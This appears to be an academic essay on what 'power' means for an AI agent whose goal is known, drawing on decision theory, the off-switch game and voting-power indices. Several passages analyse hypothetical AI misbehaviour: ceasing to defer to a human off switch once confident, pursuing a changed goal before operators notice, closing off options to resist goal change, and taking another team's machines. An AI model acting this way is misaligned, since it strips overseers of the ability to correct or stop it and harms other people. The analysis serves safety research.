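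Later work applies both approaches to language models. The assistant in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) lists possible goals in ordinary language and updates how likely it considers each one during the conversation. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains coding assistants to help programmers complete more tasks more quickly, without needing to know what a programmer intends. This is meant to avoid a common failure where an assistant starts well but then writes the wrong functions.

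Increasing one person's control can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives an example in which a bystander could bring about various outcomes before an assistant began helping a user, but afterward everything the bystander did led to the same outcome. So an assistant that doesn't need to know its user's goal still has to consider whose control it is increasing.

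## What power means once the goal is known

At a point credence, POWER is just the known goal's optimal value, so an observer who knows an AI's goal may wonder whether she still needs the word "power". Suppose that nothing about the world is uncertain either, and that the AI always finds the best plan. If the AI in the running example has goal A, staying on is worth 1 and accepting shutdown is worth 0. If B and C disappeared, staying on would still be worth 1. Adding that staying on gives the AI more options would not change her forecast or explain anything the two values don't already explain.

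Someone could call an AI powerful if it can pursue its own ends effectively and without giving anything up. Gallow points out that power in this sense is useful by definition, so its usefulness is uninteresting. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if the AI gives up nothing to get them, but nobody concludes that superintelligent AIs will seek either.

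If power means optimal value, an AI with goal S that has already shut down has the most power possible, although it has nothing left to decide. Political scientists who measure voting power face a similar problem, because a voter may get what she wants by luck. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, defend a measure of how close outcomes come, on average, to what a voter wants. To allow for luck, they compare each voter with an imaginary one who has no say in the decision.

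We can make the same correction here. In state S, an AI with goal S gets 1, but so would an AI with no control over anything, so the difference is 0. An AI with goal A that has stayed on also gets 1. If someone sent it to A, B or C at random, it would get 1/3 on average, so the difference is 2/3. These figures fit the ordinary idea of power better, but they don't help with forecasting. An AI with goal S would rather have S for certain than a 90% chance of bringing it about by its own efforts, even though its efforts make a difference only in the second case.

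The sceptical view is correct if the AI has nothing to learn, its goal and the people in control of it will stay the same, only its own success is in question, and the observer can work out the best plan. These conditions are rarely all true. When one of them fails, "power" can be a useful word even for someone who knows the goal.

### Options worth keeping because the agent is uncertain

Suppose an AI wants a prize behind one of two doors and may open only one. It thinks each door is equally likely to hide the prize, but tomorrow someone will reveal where it is. If the prize is worth 1 to the AI, opening a door now is worth 1/2, and waiting is worth 1 as long as the delay doesn't make the prize less valuable. An observer who knows exactly what the AI wants should therefore still expect it to keep both doors available. If someone were about to lock one of the doors today, the AI would give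 up anything worth less than 1/2 to prevent it.

Optimal value already includes this benefit, so adding "power" to it would count the benefit twice. But optimal value doesn't show what the benefit depends on. An AI that is holding the prize and an AI that is waiting in front of the doors both have a value of 1. Locking a door would lower the waiting AI's value by 1/2 and leave the other AI's value unchanged, so only the waiting AI has a reason to guard the doors. We can measure what the waiting AI's options are worth by subtracting the value of the best choice it could make now from the value of choosing after the news. If its credence in the more likely door is p, the result is 1 − p, which falls to zero as the AI becomes certain.

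The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. To see why the theorem is true, let e be a possible result of looking and let U(a given e) be the expected utility of act a after that result. The two policies are worth

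choose now: max over a of [sum over e of P(e) × U(a given e)]

look first: sum over e of P(e) × [max over a of U(a given e)].

Looking first is worth at least as much as acting right away because the agent could ignore the result and act the same way. It is worth more if some result the agent thinks possible would give it reason to change its choice. The value of reward information rests on the same inequality, with possible goals in place of possible results. But there the observer lacked the information, whereas in the door example the AI lacks it, so the benefit affects what the AI does.

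Tarsney uses a similar argument to connect information with goal-neutral power. Gathering free information never removes any of the lotteries an agent can choose, since the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing. An observer who knows the AI's goal can also calculate how much a particular piece of information is worth to it.

Good's theorem holds only if looking uses up nothing the agent values, including time. If the AI discounts by γ per day, waiting for the news about the doors is worth γ, so it waits only if γ is above 1/2. Looking must also not affect the agent's chances in other ways, as it would if asking about the prize led the owner to move it. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. Gallow mentions that having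 more options also has everyday drawbacks, since choosing among them takes more thought and other people may resent whoever has them.

In economics, *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) models an agent that first chooses a set of options and later picks one item from it. If the agent already knows what it will want, a set is worth only as much as its best item, so merging two sets is worth no more than having the better one. An uncertain agent can value the merged set more than either set alone. Suppose it is equally likely to want the left or the right door tomorrow, and opening the door it wants is worth 1. Being able to open either door is then worth 1, while being able to open only one of them is worth 1/2.

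Kreps's theorem requires that a set is always at least as good as any part of it. It also requires that if adding some items to a set makes no difference, adding them to a larger set that contains it makes none either. An agent that meets both conditions behaves as if a set were worth

sum over s of [max over x in the set of U(x, s)],

where each s is one way its tastes or circumstances might turn out. This has the same form as the average optimal value behind POWER. In POWER, the average runs over goals that the observer thinks possible. In Kreps's formula, the sum runs over possibilities that matter to the agent itself. So an AI with a single known goal may choose among positions just as if it were seeking POWER over several goals.

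An observer can also infer from this result that an AI may well be uncertain about something if it accepts a loss to keep a second option when it could already have the one that looks best for its goal. Its choices between sets of options may not show what it is uncertain about, because different lists of possibilities can fit the same choices. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) get a unique list by using a richer range of choices, between sets of lotteries.

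This kind of power depends mainly on the agent, because it comes from what the agent doesn't know. But the agent must also be able to learn the missing information from its environment. If it were never going to find out where the prize is, waiting would be worth no more than choosing now.

### Leaving the decision to someone who knows more

Uncertainty can also give an AI a reason to let someone else have power over it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person. The robot is considering an act but doesn't know how good it would be for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and let her decide whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a version in which chance sets the value of the act at the start, and only the person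 knows that value.

Suppose the robot thinks the act is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot lets the human decide, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6. Leaving the switch in working order therefore gains the robot 0.4 compared with acting at once.

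| Robot's credence that the act is good | Act at once | Let the person decide | Gain from letting her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gain from letting her decide comes from her knowledge. If she allowed the act half the time at random, deferring to her would be worth only 0.1 at a credence of 0.6, and the robot would do better to act at once. An agent that could not learn more about the goal could plan for the average of the possible goals. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, uncertainty matters when there is an off switch because the person's choice carries information.

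People also make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. If the robot's credence that the act is good is p, letting her decide is worth p − e, and acting at once is worth 2p − 1. When p is at least 1/2, the robot should let her decide if

e < 1 − p.

For the robot to defer, the person must be less likely to make a mistake than the robot is to be wrong about the act. If the robot is 95% confident that the act is good, an error rate of 6% is already too high. In the paper's model, the person can make mistakes more often than this, because she makes most of them when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

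If the robot is certain what the act is worth, letting the person decide is at best as good as acting on its own judgment, and only if she never makes the wrong choice. (The formula printed for this case has its two halves swapped, but the conclusion is correct.) So a robot that becomes more certain may stop deferring to her even though its goal is still to serve her.

An observer who knows the robot's goal therefore can't predict what it will do about the off switch without also knowing how sure it is of its own judgment and how far it trusts the person's. Even a robot that knew exactly what the person values might lack some fact that she has, and then choose something she knows to be disastrous. That gives it a reason to defer to her, but only if it wants something she knows more about. An AI with goal A that knows how to reach A has nothing to learn from her decision to switch it off.

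By leaving the switch alone, the robot gives up the ability to guarantee that the act goes ahead. It loses some goal-neutral power but expects to achieve its goal better as a result.

### What the agent could do if it wanted something else

An AI with goal S will accept shutdown even though it could stay on. In ordinary language, it has a power that it won't use. Morriss and Pansardi, in *Power*, discuss power as a dispositional concept. Fragility is also dispositional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares abilities to it. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a person can be able to raise her arm while keeping it still. On the best-known analysis, an agent is able to do whatever it would succeed in doing if it tried. This analysis has many critics. One objection is that someone with a severe phobia might succeed in holding a spider if she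 tried, yet be unable to bring herself to try.

The same entry distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when standing on the baseline with a racket and ball. Similarly, an AI that knows how to break into computers but has no network connection has only the general ability to do so. In the Anthropic incidents, a configuration error gave models the specific ability to attack real systems without changing their goals.

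Political scientists argued over how far ability depends on what someone wants. The Penrose-Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is the probability that a given voter would decide the result if every combination of the other voters' votes were equally likely. On a committee of three that decides by majority, a member decides the result when the other two disagree. They disagree in two of the four ways they can vote, so each member has an index of 1/2. If two members want the same things and always vote together, the third never decides anything, but her index is still 1/2.

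In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Braham and Holler (2005) defend power indices that ignore preferences. They define power as the ability to affect outcomes, which depends on the "game form", meaning the rules and the available strategies but not anyone's preferences. They argue that a measure of a player's power must leave out whether the player wants to use it, because being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. On this view, an AI with goal S that is still running has exactly as much power as an AI with goal A in the same position.

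Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, agree that power is about possible outcomes, not how much anyone values them. But they argue that a player's preferences can change how others treat the player, and so what the player can do. In one of their examples, whether a man on a first date has the option of continuing the evening at the woman's apartment depends partly on what she thinks he wants. In another, other governments' beliefs about how Muammar Gaddafi planned to use imported chemicals and machine parts affected what Libya's oil money could buy.

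The same thing could happen to an AI. Suppose an AI has goal A, and its operators are happy to run it but would immediately shut it down if they knew it had goal B. If its goal changed to B, it could achieve B unless the operators found out in time. So "if it wanted something else" isn't fully specified until we say whether other people find out. Napel and Widgrén's framework allows for either case. In one version, everyone reconsiders their strategy after a player's preferences change, perhaps because of a lobbyist. In the other, the change takes everyone by surprise and they carry on as before.

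Braham and Holler seem right that an AI doesn't become less powerful just because its goal gives it no reason to use its power. Napel and Widgrén are right that the goal still matters, since people may grant or refuse the AI access based on what they think its goal is. For safety purposes, it is usually best to calculate the surprise version, because operators are least able to respond to a change they haven't noticed.

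*Power and Luck* (2012) quotes a definition by the political scientist Keith Dowding that keeps an agent's own wants fixed and varies what everyone else wants. The agent has power to the extent that she would still get her way. This resembles Max Weber's older definition of power as the chance of realising one's will even against resistance. Dowding's definition is useful for an AI whose goal we know. If the AI always gets what it wants while its operators approve, it may merely be lucky. We learn how powerful it is by asking what would happen if they objected.

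It can be hard to say whether an AI is unable to do something or merely unwilling. According to Napel and Widgrén, Braham and Holler would remove an option from the game form if a phobia made someone unable to choose it, but not if the person simply disliked it. Napel and Widgrén compare a claustrophobic person with a keen dieter, both of whom always take the stairs instead of the elevator. They see no clear boundary between the two cases, since a dislike can gradually strengthen into a phobia. If developers train an AI until it never hacks, we may not be able to say whether it is unable or unwilling to hack. It would be more useful to find out how easily someone could reverse the training, because the AI's skill at hacking still matters if someone who stole the AI could remove the aversion in an afternoon.

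Schmidtchen and Steunenberg ask why anyone should care what a player can do if doing it would be irrational. For an AI, one reason is that its goal or controllers may change. If they never will, there may be little reason to care. Suppose two AIs manage company accounts and neither would ever steal, but one can move $1,000 without approval and the other can move $10 million. If each AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken over by a criminal who steals everything it can move, the expected losses are $1 and $10,000. Both AIs have the same goal, so knowing it would not help us predict which one has the larger expected loss.

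The possibility that its goal will change can also matter to the AI. Suppose it wants A now, but there is a 30% chance that someone will change its goal to B before it acts. If both A and B remain available, it gets A with probability 0.7. If it makes B impossible today, it gets A for certain. This gives it a reason to remove an option, which violates Kreps's rule that a larger set is always at least as good. Dekel and colleagues allow for such cases by letting an agent sometimes prefer commitment.

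These abilities depend on the agent and the world together, not on what the observer knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "narrow" abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal makeup, from "wide" ones, which also depend on its surroundings. Skill at hacking is narrow, while permission to move money is wide, and operators can withdraw that permission without retraining the AI.

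### What the plan takes from other people

An AI's success at its own goal doesn't show what happens to everyone else. Suppose an AI has to finish a computation by Friday and cares about nothing else. It can run the job overnight on its own machines, or take another team's machines and finish in an hour. If both plans are certain to succeed, both are worth 1 to the AI, and an observer who knows the goal still can't tell which one it will choose. If only the slower plan has a 1% chance of missing the deadline, the AI will take the other team's machines to gain 0.01 in expected value, even though that team may lose its whole project.

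The observer also has to look at other people's goals and resources to judge how much a plan takes from them. In Tarsney's pizza example, every friend had absolute power over the order. If one of them started refusing olives, the rest would lose the ability to order a pizza with olives. They would lose that power entirely because of his attitude, since nobody would have gained or lost any money.

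Power is strictly rivalrous when two agents want incompatible outcomes and neither will give way. If an AI that wants A gets it with probability 0.7, a person who wants B can get it with probability at most 0.3. Many cases fall between this one and the friendly pizza order, with agents who are rivals over some things but not others. Tarsney leaves open when agents with a wide range of goals would benefit from disempowering others. Gallow sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence's power to achieve its own ends comes at humanity's expense. That seems a reasonable starting point when we know nothing about the AI's ends, but if we know its goal, we can check whether the best plan for achieving it needs something that people also need.

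An AI can also reduce someone's power without taking anything from them. Dowding argues in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) that the power of money depends on how it is distributed. Suppose an AI with $60 million and a person with $70 million are bidding for the same building at auction. The person can outbid the AI. If the AI then earns another $20 million from customers elsewhere, the person still has $70 million but can no longer win. If her wealth had also grown by $20 million, she could still outbid the AI.

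An AI that shares a person's goal may still disempower her. Suppose both want A, and the AI makes A permanent. Judged by her present goal, she has lost nothing, but she can no longer get B if she changes her mind. Whether the AI has disempowered her depends on whether we count only what she wants now or also what she might come to want. People change their minds, so there is a good case for counting both.

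The AI's goal helps determine which plan it chooses, but how much that plan takes from others also depends on the world, including what other agents want and how willing they are to give way. The same plan could be harmless in a world with spare machines and ruinous in one without them.

### When the observer can't work out the plan

Someone watching a grandmaster play chess against a beginner knows the grandmaster's goal exactly. She still can't predict most of the moves, since reliably predicting them would require playing about as well as a grandmaster. But she can predict with confidence who will win, and she can make rough predictions about the moves. The grandmaster will probably not give away the queen for nothing, and will try to put pieces on squares from which they have many possible moves. Pieces and mobility are a kind of power in chess, and counting them helps a spectator who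 can't calculate the value of a position.

The spectator should ignore the piece count whenever she can see further ahead. If she notices that giving up the queen forces checkmate in two moves, she should predict the sacrifice. A spectator who could calculate every line to the end would never need to count pieces. What she should count also depends on the goal. In a variant where the first player to lose every piece wins, an extra queen is no longer an obvious advantage. The spectator still needs a rule of thumb when she knows the goal, but knowing it helps her choose a good one.

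The forecast of 3/4 from the running example can reappear in this way even when the goal is known. Suppose an observer knows that an AI wants a particular file and will do whatever gets it. The file is on one of four computers. The AI knows which, but the observer doesn't, and she thinks them equally likely. The AI can stay on its present network, where it can reach one of the computers, or move permanently to another network, where it can reach the other three. She should forecast that it will move with probability

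1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

An observer who knows the AI's goal but can't tell which end state it is heading for makes the same calculation as one who doesn't know the goal. Her forecast could also change if she counted folders instead of computers, and she can't tell from the goal which to count.

She can sometimes use experience instead of such counts. If the side with an extra queen won 190 of the last 200 games between players of similar strength, she has good evidence for a forecast of about 95%, without assuming that any possibilities are equally likely. Chess has a huge record of games with the same goal and rules, but there is no comparable record of highly capable AIs with a given goal in a given situation, so rules of thumb about their behaviour have much weaker support.

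Even a good record of past outcomes can mislead an observer when the agent is highly capable. Most chess players who are a queen down have made a mistake. A grandmaster who gives up a queen on purpose has probably seen an advantage in doing so, so the usual 5% chance of winning is far too low an estimate. Similarly, if a highly capable AI freely gives up resources, an observer who trusts its planning should suspect that its plan doesn't need them before concluding that it has become less likely to succeed.

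A real AI can't always calculate the best plan either, and may use a rule of thumb instead. Chess programs have long scored positions partly by counting pieces because they can't search every game to its end. A program that searches only a few moves ahead may capture a queen that its opponent has offered as a trap. Similarly, an AI that has learned that resources usually help may gather them even when its known goal doesn't require any. An observer who knows about this habit can predict the AI's behavior better than one who works out the best plan and assumes the AI will follow it.

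If only the observer relies on the rule of thumb, and not the AI itself, her reliance reflects the limits of what she can calculate. Two people watching the same AI pursue the same known goal might then reasonably disagree about whether its power is worth measuring, because only one of them can work out its plan.
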